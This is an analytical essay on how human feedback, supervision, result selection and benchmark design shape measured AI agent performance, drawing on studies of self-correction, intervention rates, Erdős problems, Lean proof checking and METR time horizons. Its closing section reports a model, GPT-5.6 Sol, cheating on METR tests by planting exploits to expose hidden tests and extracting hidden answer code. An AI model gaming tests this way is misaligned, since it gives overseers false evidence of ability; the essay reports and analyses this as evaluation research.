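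Without hints, the two tasks average 0.24, the same as the whole subset, so the subset may contain few other tasks. GPT-4o also dates from 2024 and does poorly on this benchmark. It completed 13% of tasks in the main test, while the newer GLM-5 completed 45%. A model that reads the map correctly would gain nothing from the population figures.

Fu and colleagues contrast the hints with the agent's attempts at self-improvement, which also involved feedback. The agent worked through a set of tasks, received a written comment on each checkpoint it had missed, and drew up lessons for itself. Some comments were quite specific, such as an instruction to ask the human resources department who maintains the company website. The agent then did the same types of task with new details. Its score rose only from 0.20 to 0.24 on hard tasks and fell from 0.61 to 0.50 on easy ones. So GPT-4o could use help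 with its current task but was bad at applying earlier feedback to a new one.

### Finding a mistake and fixing it

Researchers have disagreed since at least 2023 about whether models can correct themselves. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) reported that the models of the time could not improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023) narrowed the problem to finding errors, since models could correct an error once they knew where it was.

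Vague doubt could even make a model's answers worse. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), models performed worse when a user challenged their answers. If the user asks "are you sure?" about right and wrong answers alike, the question doesn't help the model tell them apart, and a model that gives in will abandon some correct answers.

Outside feedback can come from tools as well as people. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* also cites earlier work in which models improved their code after seeing the results of running it, and checked their answers better with search engines and calculators. An agent that can run tests can find out without human help whether its work passes, and sometimes the error messages show what went wrong.

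More recent models still gain little from reviewing difficult work without help. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including essay questions from the California bar exam. Each problem has a checklist of about ten criteria for a good answer. When the models could revise their answers over five turns with no guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and finished at 31.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 points. When the models were told after each turn which criteria they had failed to meet, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4% by the fifth turn, 79.7 points above its first attempt.

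That gain is so large because the feedback came from the marking scheme and listed the points each answer had missed. Large models could make almost any change they were told to make, but they couldn't work out which changes their answers needed. Smaller models also had trouble making the changes, and Llama 3.1 8B gained only 28.7 points from the same kind of feedback.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, made the comparison more cleanly. They asked a model to improve the same flawed answer with and without feedback, so it got a second attempt either way.

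For one set of tests, the researchers planted errors in good answers. In one case, they removed the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive accounts, so it would delete every account. Gemini 3 Flash needed feedback far less than Qwen3-8B, a much smaller and weaker model. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the planted errors without feedback and 95.6% with it, while Qwen3-8B fixed 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with it.

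Gemini 3 Flash found most of these errors by itself, whereas the models in *RefineBench* improved very little. The two studies tested different models on different kinds of mistakes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues made small changes to answers written by another strong model, while Lee and colleagues had each model revise its own work. A model has already missed its own mistakes once, and it may well miss them again for the same reason.

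The researchers also used complaints from real conversations. Gemini 3 Flash dealt with 70% of these without seeing them and 89% after seeing them, and Qwen3-8B went from 26% to 53%. These figures are less reliable than those for the planted errors, because the AI judge that decided whether each revision had dealt with the complaint agreed less with a human. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.24 for the real complaints and 0.81 for the planted errors. The researchers also dropped complaints that reflected one user's wishes, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan. This removed about half of the real feedback, including the part that a model would find hardest to guess.

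Their most surprising result is that comparing revisions can hide the benefit of feedback. Gemini 3 Flash revised answers containing a planted error, once with feedback and once without. A judge that didn't know what the error was preferred the version made without feedback in 37.8% of cases and the version made with feedback in 27.2%. Even when only the version with feedback had fixed the error, the judge chose it just 54.6% of the time. Anyone relying on this judge would have concluded that feedback does harm. Earlier studies that found user feedback too noisy to help had used similar comparisons.

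Some models also fail to use good feedback. *Feedback Friction* (2025) describes models resisting outside corrections and rules out the model's confidence, its familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as causes. Changing how the models sampled their answers helped only modestly, and the cause remains unknown. The near-perfect scores in *RefineBench* are consistent with this, because adding a missing point to an essay is easier than redoing a calculation. GPT-4o's event plan, whose score stayed at 0.72 despite a full explanation, looks like the same problem, although poor arithmetic could also explain it.

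### How often people step in

Outside experiments, people still step in often. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's own researchers use coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded and estimated how long each task would have taken a person. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated at 4–8 hours of human work involved at least one human intervention, though a substantial minority involved none.

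Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among the company's own users fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, the success rate on these users' hardest tasks doubled, according to Claude's assessment of the transcripts.

As Claude Code users gain experience, they give the agent more freedom but also interrupt it more often. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions behind them. Experienced users interrupt in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who have used it only about ten times. Anthropic's explanation is that a new user who approves every step rarely has a reason to interrupt, whereas an experienced one lets the agent run and steps in when something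 goes wrong. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would raise the interruption rate even if their habits stayed the same.

Claude Code also stops of its own accord, and on complex tasks it asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by cause. The most common causes were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
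|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| To clear up a request that was vague or left something out | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
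| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In only about a third of the interruptions did people supply missing context or correct the agent. Some of the others happened because the person had lost patience or already had what they wanted, so a raw count of interruptions overstates how often people correct the agent's mistakes.

*Atria Dawn* (Guo, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an AI model by the team that developed it, gives the most detailed breakdown of human help during the work. The team studied its own project, using agent logs and 769 task records from 56 participants. Nearly all the tasks involved AI agents. Participants recalled the most serious difficulty in each task and how work resumed. Among the 588 tasks with a usable answer, human intervention resolved the difficulty in 76.0%, the agent recovered by itself in 23.0%, and the difficulty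 remained unresolved in 1.0%.

In 35.2% of the 588 tasks, people added context or clarified the requirements, and in 34.7% they diagnosed the problem or changed the method. They edited part of the work themselves in 3.2% and took over in only 0.7%, or about four tasks. So when these agents got stuck, they could usually do the work once someone gave them information or a better method.

The 76.0% covers only the worst difficulty in each task, as a participant remembered it afterwards, so it isn't the share of all errors that people fixed. An agent may have fixed twenty smaller errors that nobody reported. Participants were also describing their own usefulness, on a project whose developers were writing the paper. The split between kinds of help is probably more trustworthy than the total, since participants had less reason to favour one kind over another, though adding context is hard to distinguish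 from diagnosing a problem.

Guo and colleagues also found that help with one task didn't carry over to the next. The researcher remembered the lesson, but it otherwise stayed in the session or its records, so later tasks needed similar diagnoses again. Fu and colleagues' agent, which used a much older model, had the same weakness.

### Why intervention counts don't measure the value of help

None of these figures shows how the work would have turned out if people had stayed away. People choose when to step in, and they mostly do so when a task is hard or going badly. Take an invented company whose agent works on 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones:

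| | Success if left alone | Success with help | Tasks where people step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 90% | 95% | 10 of 100 |
| Hard tasks | 30% | 60% | 80 of 100 |

Help raises success on both kinds of task. But the company's records would show that the agent succeeded in 64% of the tasks where people stepped in and 79% of those where they didn't. Someone reading the records without knowing which tasks were hard would conclude that help lowered the success rate.

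Counting how many successes involved an intervention misleads in the opposite direction, because it makes the agent look more dependent on help than it is. On the hard tasks, 48 of the agent's 54 successes (89%) involve an intervention, but the agent would have succeeded in 24 of those 48 cases without one, assuming that help never spoils a good result. OpenAI's "over half" is a figure of this kind. It could be true whether the agents would have failed nearly all of those tasks alone or completed most of them.

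Intervention counts also include help the agent didn't need. If the analyst points out a wrong total just before the agent's own check would have caught it, that still counts as a human correction. So does asking for a different chart as a matter of taste. A distracted analyst who misses a real mistake, however, lowers the count. The fall from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions could therefore reflect better agents, easier tasks, shorter sessions or less attentive users. The higher success rate on hard tasks makes inattention less likely as the whole explanation, but that rate covers only the hardest category, while the intervention figure is an average per session.

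Measuring the value of an intervention requires withholding it at random. A company could let its staff write corrections as usual, deliver a random half of them to the agent, and compare the results. It would have to limit the experiment to tasks where mistakes do little harm and can be undone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did something similar for single answers, but none of the three field studies did it for long tasks.

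### Whether users hold agents back

Anthropic concludes from its data that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". If Anthropic is right, much of the supervision people provide is unnecessary, and the intervention counts overstate how much agents depend on it.

Part of the evidence is how long Claude Code works in a single turn before it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted. A typical turn lasts about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. The company infers that better models weren't the only cause, and that users were also learning to trust the agent with work it could already have done.

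This is reasonable, but a smooth rise has other explanations, including improvements to the product and changes in who uses it, both of which Anthropic mentions. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled by mid-February. Duration is also a poor measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same work in less time.

Anthropic also compares its figures with those of METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas only one in a thousand turns in Claude Code lasted longer than about 42 minutes. METR's figure is a person's working time, while Anthropic's is the agent's running time, so an agent that does five hours of human work in 40 minutes would fit both. Anthropic concedes in the same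 post that the two aren't directly comparable, but concludes that together they suggest people give models less latitude than the models can handle.

"Can handle" is also a loose standard if it includes an agent that fails half the time, and METR's tests have no real-world consequences. A user whose agent might damage a customer database has good reason to supervise it more closely than a tester does. Claude's reasons for stopping also give mixed support to the claim that it can handle more freedom. Perhaps it could have chosen between approaches itself in many of the 35% of stops where it offered a choice. But more freedom wouldn't have helped when it lacked a password or needed a person to tell it something about the system.

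The best support for an overhang is that Anthropic's staff intervened less as their success rate rose, though this doesn't show how much further they could cut back. OpenAI's more recent data also show rising success rates, but OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant steering, particularly on complex tasks. The companies don't necessarily disagree, since people may supervise easy tasks too closely and still be essential on hard ones.

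### Whether people can supervise agents well

The value of supervision also depends on the supervisor. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions, those that ran into trouble, such as errors, failed tests or a frustrated user, ended in verified success 4% of the time when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and 15% when the user seemed to be an expert. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without having produced any code, while other users abandoned 5–7%. Experts probably diagnose problems better, but some users may also have been rated as more expert because they rescued a session.

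Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that working with agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Users who must approve one action after another stop reading what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. Agents also produce plans, tool calls and text faster than anyone can review them, so people look for shortcuts. In one study they cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

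The argument builds on an older one about industrial automation. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. By the same reasoning, an analyst who has let an agent write her reports for a year may no longer notice that the northern total looks odd. If so, she would be losing the ability to give the kind of help the Atria Dawn agents needed most often.

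Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and ran no experiments. Much of their evidence comes from earlier kinds of automation or from chatbots, and they describe some of it as preliminary, such as a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. They show convincingly that people can oversee agents badly, but not how often this happens.

The field data are consistent with their worry but don't settle it. On the Atria Dawn project, the median number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5 in four weeks among a group of 22 participants. Many researchers there switched off permission requests so that long runs wouldn't stall. On Anthropic's service for software developers, 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Both percentages are probably too high, because Claude sometimes misclassified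 actions as having human involvement when they had none. People were thus watching agents less closely on complex work, where agents most often need steering.

Anthropic interprets its own data more hopefully, taking the higher rate of interruption among experienced users as a sign that they are paying attention. It advises governments not to require approval of every action. Mitchell and colleagues would agree that constant approvals don't work, but they want developers to add deliberate pauses at important moments, and employers to rotate supervisors and make sure they keep practicing their skills. The two sides disagree about whether people left to monitor an agent in their own way will notice the mistakes that matter. Interruption rates can't settle this, because they include needless interruptions and exclude mistakes that nobody noticed.

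One could test this directly by planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many its supervisors catch with and without the pauses. The test would also need to include fields other than programming. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run it and see whether it works, whereas in some other fields checking an agent's output takes as much expertise as producing it.

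## Who checks the results and chooses which to keep

A person can make an agent look better without helping it during the work, by running it several times and keeping the best result. Counting interventions during the work would not detect this, because the person's only input is to choose a result at the end.

### Five tries and one choice

Suppose the sales agent answers a hard question correctly 20% of the time, and the analyst asks it five times. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one answer is right is:

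1 − 0.8^5 = 67%

She ends up with the right answer 67% of the time if she can recognise it, but only 20% of the time if she picks at random. The agent does the same work in both cases, so her judgement adds 47 percentage points. Some benchmark scores are achievable in practice only if somebody has this judgement. Pu and colleagues, for example, counted a task as solved if one of three runs succeeded, but a user benefits only if they know which run to keep.

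Real checkers make mistakes. If the analyst accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, 100 answers divide up like this:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts | 18 | 16 |
| She rejects | 2 | 64 |

She judges 82 of the 100 answers correctly, but only 18 of the 34 she accepts are right, or 53%. If she asks up to five times and stops at the first answer she accepts, she gets a right answer 46% of the time, a wrong one 41% of the time and nothing 13% of the time. Even with unlimited tries, the answer she eventually accepts is wrong 47% of the time.

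Accepting fewer wrong answers would help a great deal. If she accepted only 2% of them, 92% of the answers she accepted would be right. When wrong answers are written persuasively, she accepts more of them, and that share falls.

A checker who copes with routine questions can also be nearly useless on very hard ones, because the agent gets so few of them right. If the agent is right only 2% of the time, the original checker accepts about 2 right answers and 20 wrong ones out of every 100 she checks, so only 8% of the answers she accepts are right.

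### What 700 attempts produced

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for every stage of checking an AI agent's work on unsolved mathematics problems. Paul Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician, posed many hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In December 2025 a team at Google DeepMind ran an agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that the site then listed as open.

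Aletheia does some of the checking itself. One part writes a solution, another, the verifier, looks for errors, and a third revises. They repeat this until the verifier approves a solution or Aletheia reaches a limit. People then graded the solutions the verifier had approved.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers the AI verifier approved | 212 |
| Answers people could mark right or wrong | 200 |
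| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and about the intended problem | 13 |
| Apparently new | 5 |

Of the gradable answers, 31.5% were technically correct, but only 6.5% answered the question that Erdős meant. On a set of PhD-level exercises, by contrast, Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of the problems, and over 82% of those answers were right, according to *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). The arithmetic above predicts such a drop in accuracy when problems get harder, though the exercises probably also had clearer statements. The team had too few experts to grade the other 488 answers to the Erdős problems, so nobody knows how many good ones the verifier rejected.

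The 50 answers that were correct but did not address the intended problem came from problem statements that were flawed or that Aletheia misread. Most often, Aletheia misunderstood a technical term because nobody had given it the definitions on Bloom's site. This is the same underspecification problem, but here the agent returned a valid proof of a different statement, and an expert had to notice the mismatch.

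The team spent less effort checking the mathematics than finding out whether each problem was the one Erdős intended and whether somebody had already solved it. At one stage they believed they had nine new solutions, but further searching and advice from outside experts reduced the number to five.

### How mathematicians assign credit

Feng and colleagues sorted the 13 results into four groups. Aletheia fully solved two problems and partly solved three others. For three more, it produced a solution that people later discovered in the literature. For the last five, it found an existing published solution. The team claims no novelty for the last two groups, and its experts thought that none of the solutions in the first two would make a research paper by itself.

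Problem 397 shows why the groups matter. Aletheia found a counterexample, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's AI system Aristotle later found the same one. The problem then turned out to closely match a question on a 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The proof was correct, but the result was not new. The models may also have absorbed such solutions in training, a risk the DeepMind team calls "subconscious plagiarism".

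*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that mathematicians generally regard these early solutions as low-hanging fruit. Much of the AI contribution was literature search. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists ten Erdős problems for which the model located published solutions missing from the site. Scientific American, citing a page started by the mathematician Terence Tao, reports that AI tools have helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October 2025, and most of that help was also literature search. Finding a forgotten paper is useful, but it shows a different ability from proving something new.

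*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* proposes rating each result twice, once for how much the AI did and once for how much the result matters to mathematics. The team rated its own results this way:

| | Mainly human | Collaboration | Essentially autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible novelty | | | Three Erdős problems |
| Minor novelty | | | One Erdős problem |
| Publishable research | Two papers | Two papers | One paper |
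| Major advance or breakthrough | | | |

The table has four Erdős problems where the earlier paper had five new solutions, because it leaves out problem 935.

The one publishable paper in the autonomous column calculates eigenweights, which are certain constants in geometry. Aletheia produced all of the paper's mathematics without human intervention, so "essentially autonomous" is a fair description of the proof. But people framed the problem. It came from earlier work by three mathematicians, including Tony Feng, who is on the DeepMind team, and the team gave it to Aletheia after an earlier model had solved a special case. People also wrote the final text and took responsibility for the result, because they believe that only a human author can answer for a paper's contents.

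### A fixed set of problems

Classifying successes doesn't show how often a system fails. Tao has complained that people announce AI successes but not failures. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe this in *FrontierMath Erdős* as "a numerator without a denominator". Tao also points out that outsiders can't tell how much mathematicians guided the AI, what the attempts cost or how much of a solution was already in the literature.

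Adamczewski, who works at Epoch AI, and Bloom responded with a benchmark of 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026. Bloom had criticised using his whole site as a benchmark because the problems vary so much in difficulty. For this one, he chose the problems he considered most interesting and difficult from 652 unsolved ones, and included only those for which a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

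Five models got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours and no human guidance. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Astra also disproved Erdős's problem 1 during the same run, but the solution cost $405, and the researchers left it out of the score. Astra was able to exceed the budget because they had metered it at an older model's lower prices.

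Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, and the further attempts brought the total to over $220,000. The five solutions show what Astra can sometimes do, but the score of two out of 68 better measures what it achieves in one attempt at a fixed price.

The repeated attempts also show why the five-tries formula can mislead. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four. It solved problem 1 in two of four attempts, and two others in one of three each. But it failed in all 172 attempts on another 56 conjectures. Across these 61 conjectures, it succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or about 7%. If every attempt had had an independent 7% chance of success, Astra would have solved about 13 of the conjectures, not five. Extra tries help with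 problems that a model can solve some of the time, but they add little if it fails for the same reason each time.

By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's web page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. Epoch keeps outside solutions separate from the benchmark scores because a list of solved problems gives no success rate. Even so, the rapid rise from five to 17 suggests that 3% is well below what AI systems can do with other methods and larger budgets.

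### What a proof checker replaces

Software identified the 14 successful attempts among Astra's 192, so nobody had to read them all to find the good ones. Models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose small core program, the kernel, can check every step. Another program, Comparator, tests whether a submission proves exactly the required statement, uses only the permitted axioms and passes the kernel from start to finish. It also blocks tricks such as redefining a term to make the conjecture trivially true. People still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sealed environment in which Comparator runs.

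This replaces a lot of expert labour. Adamczewski and Bloom compare it with First Proof, a project in which models write ordinary mathematical prose. In the project's second round, thirty expert referees reviewed 39 AI submissions, with two or three referees for each. The organisers would have to repeat that work for every new system.

A formal checker accepts almost no wrong proofs, so the problem of the analyst's 53% largely disappears and further tries can only help. But it can reject good mathematics that a model fails to translate into Lean. When an OpenAI model solved a well-known Erdős problem about distances between points, its proof in ordinary language took 18 pages. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the prose version could cite. A model could therefore find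 the right argument for one of the 68 conjectures and still score nothing because it failed to write the proof in Lean.

Lean also can't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. For 18 of the 68 conjectures, an AI system translated the problem into Lean and Bloom checked each translation. For the rest, he chose among existing versions where there were several. Epoch says its staff aren't Lean experts and has sought further review.

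Problem 741 concerns the "density" of a set of numbers, which has more than one definition. In an earlier project, an agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, and a third version remains open. These results can all be formally correct, but somebody still has to decide which version Erdős was asking about. Erdős's own wording doesn't always settle this. Aletheia solved problem 75 as his paper stated it, and outside experts then told the DeepMind team that Erdős had stated it wrongly.

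People usually choose the problem too, though software can also do this. *An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37* (2026) describes AutoMath, a program that searches for open problems, keeps a queue of candidates and picks which to attempt. Users can configure it but don't have to supply a problem. A program can therefore find an open question, though finding one worth answering is harder. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that working out what the crucial intermediate results should be is often much harder than proving them. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark doesn't test that skill.

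Not all open problems suit formal proofs. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes another Epoch benchmark, in which many solutions are objects that a purpose-built program can test. A mathematician must confirm a solution before it counts in the benchmark's headline chart. Epoch removed two problems from the benchmark in July 2026 because their checking programs couldn't reliably recognise correct solutions.

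### Software that passes its tests

Programmers also have an automatic checker, the test suite, which runs a program and compares its behaviour with what it should do. A test suite is much weaker than a proof checker because it covers only the cases somebody thought of and usually doesn't check whether other people can read and maintain the code. METR has twice compared test results with the stricter standard of whether a project would *merge* the change, meaning add it to the shared code.

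METR's *Research Update* (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent couldn't see the tests, and its work passed them 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the changes by hand and judged none ready to merge.

Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. If half of all passing changes were good enough to merge, all four in a sample this size would still fall short about 6% of the time, so four is too few to show that passing work is never usable. The kinds of failure are more informative. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and one didn't do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one. The people who maintain the projects had spent an average of 1.3 hours on the original tasks, so by this rough estimate the agent's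 work would still have saved time.

In the later study, by METR (2026), four real maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repairs. The changes came from five models released between 2024 and 2025, and 31 of the changes had failed the tests. For comparison, the maintainers reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

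The reviewers accepted only 68% of those 47. METR used this rate as the baseline, so a model whose changes the reviewers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

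Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written by the project's standards. Code that hundreds of people must maintain has to be written well, but an analyst who needs a script once may not care about style, so the tests could be closer to the right standard for her.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI found that tests from real projects sometimes reject valid solutions, because the programmer wrote them to check one particular change. METR assumed that this didn't happen in its sample, and found the problem in only one of the 27 issues it checked. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is well out of date, and METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the style problems. The study shows that code can pass tests without deserving to be merged, but the size of the gap it measured may not apply to current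 agents.

### Human work goes through reviewers too

A defender of AI can reply that people's work also looks better after selection, and that few human achievements would count if selection disqualified them. Mathematicians throw away most of their ideas, journals reject papers, and programmers revise their code after comments.

METR's figures support part of this reply. Its reviewers rejected almost a third of the human-written changes, even though maintainers had already accepted them. Some of the disagreement over AI-written code must therefore come from the reviewers rather than the code.

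The same figures also favour the humans, though. All 47 human changes had already passed review, often after their authors revised them in response to comments. The sample excluded changes that a project had rejected for good. The AI changes were mostly first attempts that had passed a set of tests. Reviewers may also have recognised some of the old human changes. METR warns that it didn't compare people and AI under equal conditions.

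A fair comparison would give AI agents and people the same task statement and the same number of private attempts, or at least the same budget for them, before collecting first submissions. Reviewers who didn't know the source of each submission would apply one standard, and both sides could revise their work over the same number of rounds of comments. The comparison would also have to count the reviewers' time. METR suggests a version of this in which researchers measure how long agents and people take to produce a finished change.

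Filtering that an agent does itself should be credited to the agent. Aletheia's verifier discarded 488 answers before anyone had to read them, just as a mathematician discards bad ideas in private. But people then had to reject 187 of the 200 answers they could grade, and that work should be credited to them. Colleagues would soon stop reading a mathematician's proofs if only one in fifteen answered the question.

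*FrontierMath Erdős* meets most of these conditions for AI, since each model gets the same problems, budget and checker. However, it does not measure human performance. Mathematicians have worked on most of the 68 conjectures for decades, but there is no count of their failed attempts.

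## Human work built into autonomous benchmarks

Nobody guided the models while they worked on the Erdős conjectures, but people had already chosen the problems and set up the proof checker. Autonomous evaluations remove only the help that a person gives while the agent works. Somebody still chooses the task because software or a grader can score it. The agent also gets a complete brief, an environment with the right files, a harness, and a rule for what counts as success.

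A high autonomous score therefore shows what an agent can do after somebody has done the analyst's part of the work, so it isn't evidence that the agent could do the analyst's whole job.

### What people prepare before the run

In one of METR's tasks, the agent writes code to process payments from different time zones and in different currencies, without recording any of them twice. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, a critique of METR's method, Marcus notes that the full specification is 3,000 words long and that human experts took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes on the task. A programmer at a payments company might instead get a two-line message and spend the first day asking colleagues what the rules are.

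The software repairs in SWE-Bench Pro come from real projects, where the original programmers often left incomplete notes. According to Scale's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), human experts turned these notes into clear problem statements and lists of requirements, which specify what the code should do but not how to write it. Pu and colleagues could delete details from these tasks partly because the experts had added them.

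*Terminal-Bench* (Merrill, 2026) presents 89 tasks, each with its own environment, a set of tests and a human-written solution that shows the task is possible. An analyst who gives an agent a new problem has no such assurance, and an experienced colleague sometimes helps her most by telling her that the data can't answer her question.

### How METR turns human hours into a score

METR's *time horizon*, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is the best-known measure of autonomous performance. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

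METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR first times people on its tasks. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of 1 × 4). Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

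METR then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards 0% on very long ones:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^b)

The number b sets how steeply the curve falls. A hypothetical agent with a time horizon of two hours and a b of 1 has a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task, 80% for a 30-minute task and 20% for an eight-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes, which matters more than the two-hour horizon to a user who needs reliable work.

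The 50% success rate is also an average over different tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR times people who are new to each task, so it suggests comparing them with a new employee or a freelancer. The analyst already knows which shops moved and which sales table is final, so she might finish in half an hour a report that takes a newcomer two hours. An agent that did the report for her would then save her only half an hour.

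### Tidy tasks and messy ones

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria so that software can score them. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of ways these tasks differ from real work. None involves other agents for the model to cooperate or compete with, few require it to use a limited resource carefully, and very few punish mistakes. Automatic scoring also leaves less room for open-ended tasks and value judgements.

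The time horizon doesn't adjust for any of this, because the curve uses only how long a task takes a person. METR separately reports that agents did worse on messier tasks in its original research. Later work, such as the code reviews described earlier, found that performance fell substantially when people judged the whole result.

Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. This goes too far if an agent can do ever longer pieces of well-defined work, and I think most employers would agree.

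METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, though the horizons differed in length. The lengths are harder to apply to ordinary jobs than the growth trend, because a ten-hour time horizon refers to ten hours of work that somebody has already defined, and in many jobs defining the work takes much of the time.

### Estimates beyond the longest tasks

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's estimates. According to The Information's account of the results, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The original paper gave a time horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and a doubling time of about seven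 months.

METR's update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models are still weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

METR needed longer tasks because its previous set could no longer measure the best models. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks in the previous set were 16 hours or longer. METR called any estimate above 16 hours unreliable, and estimates below that limit were also very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with a confidence interval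 from 5 to 66 hours.

Estimates for weaker models are steadier. When METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks in January, the results generally fell within the earlier confidence intervals. Longer tasks should extend the range in which the method works, but timing people on them is expensive. If METR has to estimate more of the human times instead of measuring them, the longest time horizons will depend more on expert guesses.

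### Deciding what counts as cheating

The score also depends on which successes people accept. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

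METR estimated Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted these attempts as failures and at over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The higher figure is mostly extrapolation, because the test had only five tasks of 16 hours or more. METR doesn't consider any of the values a reliable measure of Sol's ability.

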